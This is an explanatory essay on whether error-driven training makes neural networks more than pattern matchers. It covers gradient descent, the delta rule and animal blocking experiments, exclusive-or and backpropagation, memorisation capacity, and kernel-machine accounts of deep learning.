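# Does training on errors give neural networks more than pattern matching?

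## The claim that neural networks only match patterns, and how they are trained

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers start with random weights and run an automatic procedure that adjusts them, over many examples, until the outputs are close to what the engineers wanted. Networks trained this way recognise faces, predict the shapes of proteins and, as large language models, write the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

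Critics often say that neural networks only match patterns. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models work by "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". A common reply is to point to how the models are trained. Kelsey Piper answered Harper in early 2026, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, that guessing the next word is only the first thing developers train a model to do, and that later stages push it towards following instructions and giving accurate answers. Dean Ball (2024), in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, had already argued that reinforcement learning was proving the "glorified autocomplete" critics wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and the high-scoring ones become more likely. The idea behind the reply is that a machine changed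 by its mistakes must be more than a fixed pattern recogniser, but whether that follows depends on what the corrections do.

### Loss, weights and gradient descent

An error signal is any information about how a learner's output differed from what was wanted, provided that information is used to change the learner. In most neural networks it is a loss, a single number that grows as the output gets worse.

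Suppose the whole network is one weight w, the output is w times the input x, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the wanted output 6. With w = 1 the network outputs 2. If the loss is the squared difference, it stands at (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2(wx − 6)x, which comes to −16 here, so raising w a little lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves w against the slope, by a small fraction of it that engineers call the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2 and the loss falls to 0.64. The next step takes w to 2.92, and further steps close in on 3. A real network follows the same rule for all its weights at once:

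w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of all the weights, L(w) is the average loss over a batch of examples, ∇L(w) is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and η is the learning rate.

This rule moves each weight in the direction that would have made the latest outputs less wrong, without reference to reasons. Any set of weights with a low loss satisfies it, whether the network stores the answers or works them out. Engineers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them to test whether the loss is also low on new inputs. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set. Out-of-distribution inputs differ from the training inputs in some systematic way, such as sums longer than any in training, or street scenes in snow when every training photograph was taken in summer. A network that has only memorised its examples will fail the ordinary test, but one that relies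 on an accidental regularity can pass it and still fail on out-of-distribution inputs.

### The three stages of training a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, and an "error" is something different in each.

In pretraining, the first stage, software cuts a large body of text into tokens, which are each about the length of a word, as Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) explains. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Using natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Because the model makes a prediction at every position, a text of reasonable length can yield thousands of training examples, as *How did large language models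 get that way* points out, and nobody has to label them. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true, so if a web page gives the wrong date for a battle, the model is trained to predict that date.

The next stage is imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, each pairing an instruction with a good response, and train the model to reproduce the responses. *The Mathematics of Teaching Machines to Think* gives a range of a few thousand to a few hundred thousand demonstrations, and notes that the loss function is the same as in pretraining. An error is now a token-by-token departure from the demonstrated response, so an equally good response in different words still incurs a loss.

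In reward training (reinforcement learning), the model writes its own answers and another system scores them. That system may be a second network trained on human rankings of answers, or a verifier, which is a program that marks an answer right or wrong. An error here is a low score. In the simplest version, the score covers the whole answer, so it doesn't identify the faulty step or supply a correct one.

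RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* describes the proportions of training with a comparison the AI researcher Yann LeCun used in 2016, in which pretraining is the bulk of the cake, imitation training is the icing, and reward training is the cherry. The lecture adds that reward training for agents may now use too much computing to be called the cherry. Commercial evidence points to a shift in the same direction. A product head at Scale AI, which sells training services and so has an interest in the story, told Big Technology that reinforcement learning had grown from probably under a quarter of the company's training work to more than half in about six months.

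Piper showed what the later stages of training change by installing GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that has only had pretraining. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with invented history about an unnamed politician. Current chatbots answer the question. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-2 is also tiny by present standards, and Piper concedes that it is a weak predictor. But there is still a difference in kind, because in ordinary text a question is not usually followed by an answer. A reader objected under the article that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that nearly all the information sits in the pretrained model. The reader is right about the form of the output, since a language model still emits probabilities for the next token after all three stages. How the model produces those probabilities is a separate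 question, which the evidence addresses.

### The evidence each side cites

*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, discusses two results that seem hard to reconcile. In 2025, a team at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, and reported a "complete accuracy collapse" on puzzles. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

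The essay's main source among the sceptics is Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. His working hypothesis is that these models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training text, which is something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, the intermediate steps work like mumbling to jog one's memory. His laboratory replaced a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University had found in 2024 that strings of dots could replace readable steps, and a 2025 study from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions.

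These findings cast doubt on the idea that the written steps record the model's thought. They are less direct evidence about what the network computes, because the experiments would give the same results if a model carried out a sound procedure internally while writing irrelevant text.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has more direct evidence on whether neural networks only match patterns. A study of hers found reasoning models solving analogy-like visual puzzles through surface-level shortcuts. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she also describes a system that answered questions about scientific diagrams very well, and kept answering when a control experiment withheld the diagrams. Something in the wording of the questions was correlated with the right answers. She compares the system to Clever Hans, a German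 horse that seemed to do sums around 1900 but was reading its questioners' faces.

Other sceptics point to the number of failures found so far. Gary Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, relies on a review of reasoning errors from Caltech and Stanford. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) lists older findings, including that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A" and that small formatting changes can shift accuracy drastically.

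Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the Apple results, telling Quanta Magazine that they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He has an obvious interest in defending OpenAI's models, and the essay reports no test of his claim. Still, every researcher the essayist spoke to granted that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

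The defenders' strongest evidence is the mathematical result itself. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how to place a given number of points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible lie exactly one unit apart. He had a grid-based construction and conjectured that no other arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI's model disproved this, and Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, reported the result as correct. An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) reports that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers called the result a milestone, but concludes that the model combined existing ideas from several subfields without pioneering any new technique. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* criticizes the announcement for lacking controls. It says that a mathematician later got a publicly available model to reproduce the result,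 and that OpenAI had probably tried many open Erdős problems before solving one.

That complaint weakens the inference that the newer model marks a leap in ability, but it doesn't show that the model retrieved the proof, since no one had written the proof down. Kambhampati can answer that verifiers give a clear training signal in mathematics and code, so a model sees enough examples of good steps to combine them into new sequences. It is also unclear whether the problem counts as out-of-distribution. Mitchell notes that outsiders don't know what the model was trained on, and that she hardly knows how to talk about transfer to new material when a system has trained on more or less all of written mathematics.

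A third group accepts that neural networks match patterns but denies that this is a criticism. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the content words in various texts with nonsense strings and asked language models to translate the result. In a sports story published on the day of the test, a player "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly returned "had 88 receptions for 884 yards", though it named the wrong teams. The examples were selected, and the full experiment has not yet been published, but they are hard to explain as mere retrieval of a text. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas consider pattern matching an ingredient of intelligence. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) extends this idea to people, arguing that they also handle everyday causal problems by matching them to familiar cases,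 because abstracting away from the specifics is rarely worthwhile.

### How a system was trained and what it computes

The contrast in the reply from training is with something like an old digit reader. The reader stores one grid of black and white cells for each digit, lays every grid over a scanned character, counts the cells that agree and reports the digit with the highest count. If it reads a smudged 7 as a 1, nothing in it changes and it will misread the same smudge again, whereas a network in training would have adjusted its weights after the error.

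But most present systems stop correcting their errors when training ends. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish the training stages from inference, when people use the model and a prompt affects the computation for that one call without updating any weights. A deployed chatbot resembles the digit reader in this respect. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, finds this arrangement odd, and says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that all learning is continual.

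How a system was made does not determine whether it only matches patterns. An engineer could draw a template for each of the ten digits by hand. A network with a single layer of weights, trained by gradient descent from random starting values on thousands of labelled digits, also ends up with what is in effect one weighted template per digit. If a learner has a separate adjustable entry for every possible input, and each error changes only the entry that caused it, training will reduce its training loss to zero but produce only a table of memorised answers, which is useless on new inputs. Meanwhile, a programmer can write out the schoolbook procedure for long addition, and the program will add numbers of any length without any training.

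How engineers trained a system is a separate question from what the trained system computes, and the answer to the first is at most evidence about the second. Scott Alexander draws much the same distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing algebra is thinking about neither. Similarly, a network trained on next-token prediction may contain any sort of machinery that predicts well. We therefore can't infer that a network only predicts words because it was trained to predict them, or that it does more than match patterns because it was trained on its errors. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* tries to connect training to computation by claiming that increasingly accurate prediction at some point requires a model of the world.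 In its example, a network needs something like a theory of the disease to reliably guess the next symptom in a case history. This is plausible as a claim about where training pressure leads, but it takes experiments to find out whether a particular network has developed such a model.

The most careful statement of the sceptical case has the same gap. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that maps each context x of limited length to a probability distribution κ(· | x) over the next token. A logical reasoner should give nearly the same distribution for two logically equivalent contexts. Training rewards matching the text and doesn't directly reward this consistency, so any consistency the model shows reflects regularities in the data, and Højer concludes that language models are "statistical pattern matchers".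 The premise about training is correct, and it shows that consistency isn't guaranteed. But describing a model as a Markov kernel shows less than it seems to, because any program that maps a bounded text to next-token probabilities is a Markov kernel, including one that contains a hand-written logic engine.

### Four meanings of "pattern matching"

Part of the trouble lies in the phrase. *Against LLM reductionism* complains that labels such as "pattern matcher" and "look-up table" smuggle in further claims, for instance that a model can only memorise by rote and cannot cope with out-of-distribution data. Writers on the subject use "pattern matching" for at least four different things:

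- Lookup is answering by retrieving a stored answer to the same input.
- Similarity-weighted recall is answering by averaging stored answers, each weighted by how much its input resembles the new one.
- Reliance on shortcuts is answering from a surface feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it.
- Substitution of equivalents is answering a new input by swapping in parts that behaved identically in training.

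These kinds of pattern matching lead to different predictions. Lookup cannot answer a new input, so the Erdős result is enough to refute it as a complete account of that model. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval is closest to similarity-weighted recall, which should get worse as inputs become less like the stored examples. Clever Hans and the missing diagrams are cases of shortcuts, which can look flawless until someone breaks the link between the feature and the answer. Substitution covers the widest range of inputs, since it handles any that permitted swaps can build out of the training data. The nonsense translations come close to substitution, but "plonges" never occurred in training, so the model has to infer from the rest of the sentence which familiar word it stands for.

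## Correcting errors compared with counting what occurs together

We can see what an error signal adds by comparing a learner that has one with a learner that only tracks which things occur together and never checks its output. Both have versions small enough to work through by hand, with a few inputs and a single layer of weights leading to the output.

### The Hebb rule and the delta rule

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. *Learning in PDP Models*, a textbook chapter on simple neural networks, turns this into a formula. If x is the activity of an input unit, t is the activity that the trainer imposes on the output unit and η is the learning rate, the weight w between the two units changes by

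Δw = η t x

If activities are 0 or 1, the product of two units' activities is 1 only when both are active, so the weight is η times the number of times they have been active together. The weight follows the correlation between the units if activities are −1 or +1.

Under the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960, the network first produces its own output y, the sum of every input times its weight. Each weight then changes by

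Δw = η (t − y) x

This is the gradient descent that moved a single weight from 1 towards 3 in the earlier example, applied to several inputs at once. The formula differs from Hebb's only in using the error t − y instead of t. But y depends on all the active inputs, so the change in one weight depends on what the others already predict, whereas under the Hebb rule each weight changes independently of the others.

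The textbook chapter gives an example where this matters. A network with four inputs has to learn the right output for four patterns. Three of the inputs are uncorrelated with the correct output, so the Hebb rule leaves their weights at zero. The remaining input is on in three of the patterns, so the network responds identically to all three, although the correct output for one of them is the opposite. Some set of weights gets all four patterns right. Starting from zero, the delta rule gets only one pattern right after the first pass, but is very close to the solution after twenty. A theorem guarantees that if some set of weights fits every training pattern, the delta rule, with a small enough learning rate, brings the error on each pattern arbitrarily close to zero.

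Counting can still work better on easy problems. In the teaching simulations of CompCogNeuro, a Hebbian rule learned to sort non-overlapping patterns faster than an error-driven rule. When the patterns for the two categories overlapped, the error-driven rule learned the task without much difficulty, but the Hebbian rule tended to get a pattern wrong if its most strongly correlated inputs also appeared in the other category.

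### Blocking

Animal psychologists reached the delta rule by another route. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an equation for how an animal comes to expect an event, such as a shock, after a signal, such as a tone. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, give it as

ΔV = αβ(λ − V_T)

V is the strength of one signal's association with the event, and V_T is the summed strength of all the signals present on that trial. λ is the maximum strength the event can support, and α and β are learning rates. If λ is the target, V_T the output and αβ the learning rate, this is the delta rule for inputs that are either present or absent. Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, note one difference, which is that Rescorla and Wagner set β to 0.2 when the event occurred and 0.1 when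 it did not. Earlier theories had compared λ with the strength of each signal alone, so signals could not compete.

A short calculation shows the competition between cues. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the target is 1, and all weights start at zero. On the first trial, cue A appears alone and the event follows. The error is 1, so A's weight rises to 0.5. Two more such trials raise it to 0.75 and then 0.875. Now A appears with a new cue, B, and the event follows again. The network's output is already 0.875, so the error is 0.125 and B's weight rises by only 0.0625. If A and B had appeared together on the first trial, the error would have been 1 and B's weight would have risen by 0.5.

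| Training before the joint trial | Output on the joint trial | Error | B's gain, delta rule | B's gain, Hebb rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trials with A alone | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A learner that counts how often things occur together credits cue B equally whether or not cue A, presented with it, already predicts the event, because B and the event occurred together once in each case. Under the delta rule, B gains little when A already predicts the event, an effect psychologists call blocking.

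Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, described the effect in rats before the equation existed. His rats pressed a bar for food while a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. Frightened rats press less, so he measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means no fear, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing during the signal. Rats that had eight trials with noise and light together later showed strong fear of the light alone, with a median ratio of .05. When sixteen trials with the noise alone came before those eight, the ratio was .45, about the same as the .44 in rats that had never experienced the light with a shock.

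Some of Kamin's further results also fit the arithmetic. With a more sensitive test, he found that his blocked rats had learned slightly about the light, and that one joint trial produced as much of this learning as eight. In the calculation above, the first joint trial brings A to 0.9375 and B to 0.0625, which add up to the target of 1, so later joint trials change nothing. At a lower learning rate, the remaining error would take several trials to disappear. Kamin also prevented blocking by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he introduced the light, which brought the ratio down to .14. In the delta rule, a stronger event has a higher target. If the target rises from 1 to 2 on the first joint trial, the error is 1.125 and B gains 0.5625.

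The error can also be negative. Suppose A's weight is 0.875, and A and B appear together with no event afterwards. The error is −0.875 and B's weight falls to −0.4375, so B is now a sign that the event will not happen. A count of joint occurrences does not change on such a trial. Kamin gave rats the noise with shocks, and then the noise and light together without shocks. After eight of these safe trials, their ratio for the pair was .41, close to no fear, but on the next trial, with the noise alone, it fell back to .17. The rats had learned to some degree that the light meant safety.

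Other researchers have had trouble reproducing blocking. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues report fifteen experiments on mice and rats, including an exact replication of a published study. None yielded a robust effect. In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, Soto replied that ten of the fifteen combined two signals to the same sense, such as two sounds. Newer theories hold that animals tend to process such a pair as a single whole, so what they learned about the first signal carries over poorly to the pair. In three of the other experiments, even the control animals hardly reacted to the added signal, so there was hardly any fear to block. Soto's explanation covers most of the failures, but he concedes that, to his knowledge, nobody had directly tested the prediction about signals to the same sense. In *Failures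 to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018) stood by their original claim. Blocking is not especially strong in people either. In one experiment of *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, 200 participants judged the causes of an allergy, and the effect was statistically detectable but only about 0.15 standard deviations.

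The equation has gaps as well. It does not explain why animals are slower to learn about a signal they have already met repeatedly with nothing following it, since an animal that expects nothing and gets nothing has made no error. Pearce and Bouton also judge that blocking probably has several causes, one of which may be that animals stop attending to uninformative signals.

These disputes concern how animals learn and do not affect the arithmetic of the delta rule, which holds in any network that uses it. Soto points out that even in animals, the evidence for error correction never came from blocking alone. He lists an effect called overexpectation, which this family of models predicted before anyone observed it. If two cues have each reached a weight of 1 separately and then appear together before the same event, the output is 2 and the error is −1. Both cues lose strength even though the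 event keeps occurring, whereas a counter would keep adding to both.

### Exclusive-or and hidden units

The theorem about the delta rule holds only if suitable weights exist, and for some simple tasks they don't. The standard example is exclusive-or, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 when both or neither are. A single layer computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

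where b is an adjustable constant. With both inputs off, the output is b, and with both on it is w₁ + w₂ + b. These add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The outputs for the two cases with one input on add up to exactly the same amount. But the wanted outputs add up to 0 in the first pair of cases and 2 in the second, so no choice of weights can be right. Rounding the output to 0 or 1 at some threshold doesn't help, because two numbers below the threshold cannot have the same sum as two numbers above it. The best that the delta rule can do is settle around an output of 0.5 for every input.

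Counting what occurs together does no better, because each input is on equally often when the answer is 1 and when it is 0. CompCogNeuro includes a task of this kind, labeled "Impossible", and notes that people would find it fairly trivial because they can attend to the whole pattern. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made such limits famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which contributed to a decline in interest in neural networks.

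Adding a hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. If the hidden unit h comes on only when both inputs are on, then y = x₁ + x₂ − 2h gives the required outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The hidden unit has to respond non-linearly, for instance by switching on at a threshold, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

An engineer can wire h by hand, but the delta rule can't train it. The rule needs a target for each unit it trains, and the training data contain targets only for the output. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, works out an error signal for the hidden unit from its effect on the output:

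error of h = f′(s) × Σ v_k (t_k − y_k)

Here v_k is the weight from h to output k, s is the summed input to h, and f′(s) is the slope of the unit's response at s. Each weight into h then changes by η times this error times its input, which is the delta rule again. The response has to be smooth because a hard threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

In the exclusive-or network, suppose both inputs are on but h is only at 0.5. The output is 1 when it should be 0, an error of −1. Since h acts on the output through a weight of −2, its error is (−1) × (−2) = 2 times the slope, so training raises h's activity. With more layers, the calculation repeats backwards from each layer to the one before. This procedure is the chain rule of calculus, applied to the same loss.

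Hidden layers thus let a network form features that the inputs do not contain, such as "both are on". But the old guarantee no longer holds, because gradient descent in a network with hidden layers can settle on weights that don't solve the task even when other weights would. The exclusive-or example also shows how the error signal and the architecture contribute differently. The architecture determines which functions a network can compute, and correcting errors selects among them. A single-layer network cannot compute exclusive-or, however many errors the trainer corrects.

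### The error signal in next-token training

A language model in pretraining uses the same kind of error at its output. For each token i in its vocabulary, the network computes a score z_i, and it converts the scores to probabilities by

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If token c actually comes next, the loss is −log p_c, which equals −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j). The slope of the second term with respect to any score z_i is p_i. The first term adds −1 for the token that occurred and nothing for the others. So

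∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i

where y_i is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent moves against the slope, in proportion to y_i − p_i, and this is target minus output, as in the delta rule. The weights from the last hidden layer to the scores change by this error times the hidden activity. Backpropagation carries the error to the layers below.

Suppose a text reads "She drank a cup of tea", and before the last word the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and all other tokens a combined 0.1. The push on the score for "tea" is +0.4, the push on "coffee" is −0.3, and the other tokens share −0.1. The pushes always add up to zero. Each token that did not occur receives a downward push equal to the probability the model gave it, so the most confident wrong predictions receive the largest corrections. Hoppe and colleagues describe the corresponding process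 in their two-layer networks, where a cue loses weight towards every outcome it wrongly predicted.

Pretraining therefore does more than reinforce what the text contains. Each position in the text also supplies evidence against every other token in the vocabulary. This evidence is limited, because the score for "coffee" goes down when the next word is "tea", even though "coffee" would have been a good continuation. If "tea" follows this context 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, the average push on "tea" is 0.7 − p, which is zero when the model's probability p reaches 0.7. A model with a separate set of scores for each context would end up with the same probabilities as a program that counted the continuations and divided by the total. In a real network, contexts share weights, so a correction in one context changes the predictions in others. This sharing makes the results of error correction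 differ from those of counting, as they did when cues A and B shared the credit for one event.

The other limit is that pretraining corrects a model only in contexts that appear in the training text. When a model writes its own answer, it may make an early mistake and then have to continue from words that no author would have written. Pretraining provides little training on what should follow those words, but penalties on the model's own answers can cover such cases. Explicit negative examples mark whole sentences as false or unacceptable.

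### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s, a pattern recogniser that learned from its errors, was a forerunner of the single-layer digit network mentioned earlier, which learns one template per digit. It computed a weighted sum of its inputs and answered 1 if the sum passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the usual version of its training rule, the weights change by η(t − y)x, where y is the thresholded answer, so they change only when the answer is wrong, and they shift towards the right one. Widrow and Lehr's *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* traces the family from this rule through the delta rule to backpropagation. According to LibreTexts' *New Powers of Old Networks*, the networks of that early period that learned from errors were less powerful than the multilayer networks that engineers wired by hand.

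*Learning in PDP Models* shows that after Hebbian training on one example, a single-layer network responds to a new input with the stored output multiplied by the similarity between the new input and the old one. Similarity here is the dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding activities. With many examples, these responses add up, so the network produces a similarity-weighted sum of the stored outputs rather than a weighted average.

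The delta rule preserves this form. If the weights start at zero, every change adds some multiple of a training input, and the output for a new input x (before any threshold) is

y(x) = η Σ e_l (x_l · x)

where x_l is the input on training trial l and e_l is the error on that trial. The Hebb rule gives the same expression with the target t_l in place of e_l. Correcting errors therefore changes how much each training example counts, and examples that the network already got right count for nothing. The comparison by resemblance remains. In a network with hidden layers, training also changes the features on which the last layer makes its comparison, so two inputs that look alike on the surface can come to count as different.

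## Pattern matching as lookup and as similarity

The crudest pattern matcher answers by lookup. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that does nothing else. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keep those in which the second person always replies sensibly, and record them on tape. When a user types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a recorded conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the user then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. The machine can talk about anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of and recorded every clever pun it makes.

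Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He grants that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes his verdict on the lookup table. He argues that a computer could generate the table from a working model of a mind, without anybody thinking up the replies, and that the table might then deserve whatever credit the model deserved. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the table-lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

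McDermott counts the possible inputs to show that nobody could build the machine. With up to 500 characters per turn and 95 characters to choose from, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible turns. Most are gibberish, so he limits the user to common English words, a few invented ones and some punctuation, which still leaves about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubes with sides of one Planck length, a distance far smaller than any particle. Over fifty exchanges, the number of branches exceeds 10^18,000.

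A programmer can shrink the table, but only by giving up pure lookup. Suppose the user says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. A table needs a separate branch for every name the user might have given. Storing the name in a slot reduces these to one branch, but McDermott objects that a program that does this is no longer a table.

The same counting applies to a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token inputs. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights can hold at most 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it cannot have a separate entry for each input and has to use the same weights for many of them. Lookup therefore cannot fully explain any real network, although a network could still look up some answers and produce the rest in another way.

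### How much networks memorise

Neural networks can memorise. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on photographs whose correct labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks still learned the training labels almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on new photographs. Gradient descent had corrected their errors just as it does with correct labels, so error correction alone does not prevent a network from acting as a lookup table for its training data.

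Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much language models can store by training them on random data. Random data have no patterns that carry over from one example to another, so a model can predict an example well only by storing it. They estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (the parameters are the weights and any other adjustable numbers). At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can store about 450 megabytes. If its training text had a trillion tokens, this would be less than 0.004 bits per token, far too little to hold the text word for word.

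The estimate varies with the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, when they learned random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on invented facts, and considers 2 to 4 bits plausible. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a large model has far less storage than its training text would need.

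When Morris and colleagues gave models more data than they could store, the models memorised less of individual examples and began to generalise. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found a trace of a similar effect even in random data. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. One adapter, trained on a large set of random sequences, did not store any of them by the paper's measure within the training budget. But training still reduced the number of bits needed to encode random sequences it had never seen, from 1,068 to about 840, because the adapter had learned the overall statistics of random tokens.

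### Nearest neighbours and kernels

A learner that compares inputs by similarity can answer new ones. The simplest version, called nearest-neighbour prediction, finds the stored example closest to the new input and returns its answer. A kernel machine uses all the stored examples at once:

f(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b

Here x is the new input, x_i is a stored example, and K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The number a_i is the weight given to example i, and b is a constant. Engineers traditionally choose K in advance. A common choice is a bell curve, which is highest when the two inputs are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. Such a machine performs similarity-weighted recall by computing a weighted sum.

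The previous section's formula for a single-layer network has this form, with the dot product as the kernel. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extends the idea to networks of any depth. If he is right, deep learning belongs with a method that, in his words, "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". His argument has four steps:

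1. Gradient descent is the only thing that changes the weights, and its steps are so small that the weights follow a smooth path.
2. The total loss is a sum over the training examples, so each movement of the weights is a sum of pushes, one from each example. The push from example i is −L′_i ∇f(x_i). L′_i is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on that example, and ∇f(x_i) lists how much that output would change if each weight changed slightly.
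3. When the weights move, the output for a new input x changes by the dot product of ∇f(x) with the movement. Example i therefore changes the output for x at a rate of −L′_i ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_i).
4. The final output for x is its output before training plus all of these changes, added up over the whole of training.

Domingos then defines the path kernel as

K(x, x_i) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_i) dt

where the integral runs along the path that the weights took. Two inputs are similar in this sense if small changes to the weights tended to affect their outputs in the same way during training. With this kernel, the final output is Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b, where b is the untrained network's output and a_i is an average of −L′_i over the course of training. Domingos concludes that a trained network matches each new input against all its training examples simultaneously. He thinks this explains why networks often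 fail on inputs far from their training data, and it makes him doubt that deep learning discovers new representations.

The algebra is correct given the assumption about small steps. Its implications for pattern matching depend on the kernel, and the path kernel can behave very differently from a measure of resemblance. An example is the one-weight network from the beginning of the report, whose weight went from 1 to 3 after training on a single example, the input 2 with the wanted output 6. The output is wx, so ∇f(x) is x, and the dot product between a new input x and the training input is 2x throughout training. That is 4 when x is 2 and 200 when x is 100, so by this measure 100 is fifty times as "similar" to 2 as 2 is. Domingos's formula gives an output of x + 2x = 3x, so the network correctly triples 100 although its only example was 2. The network has learned to multiply by three, even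 though the formula expresses its output as a comparison with a stored example.

### Later versions of the kernel argument

Domingos also concedes that his equation is not quite a kernel machine, because a_i and b depend on the new input x, whereas in a normal kernel machine they are the same for every input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence "difficult to interpret" and prefer to leave the errors inside the integral, so that each moment of training adds its own kernel machine.

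*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) proposed a version with fixed values of a_i. It requires the loss derivative for each example to keep the same sign throughout training, so the network can never overshoot a target. The size of the error then becomes part of the kernel. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object that a true kernel must be symmetric, while this function includes the error on the training example but not on the new input.

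Bell and colleagues derive a formula that is exact for training steps of ordinary size if the untrained network gives every input the same output. In general, the formula yields one kernel machine per training step, but these reduce to a single kernel machine if the loss derivatives stay constant. Bell and colleagues keep them constant for ordinary classifiers by treating the log-probabilities as the network's output. The loss is still −log p, so its slope with respect to log p is always −1. The changing error, p − y in the earlier notation, is now part of the gradients that the kernel compares. Because we can move the errors from the example weights into the similarity measure, there is no sharp line between the stored examples and the measure that compares them.

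*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the result to the methods engineers use to train on random batches of examples, including the popular Adam method. Its formula describes the network's average output over the random choice of batches, with a remainder that shrinks with the learning rate. The formula requires smooth activation functions. A follow-up, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026), adds a correction for the curvature of the loss. So it would be unfair to dismiss Domingos's result as an artefact of infinitely small steps.

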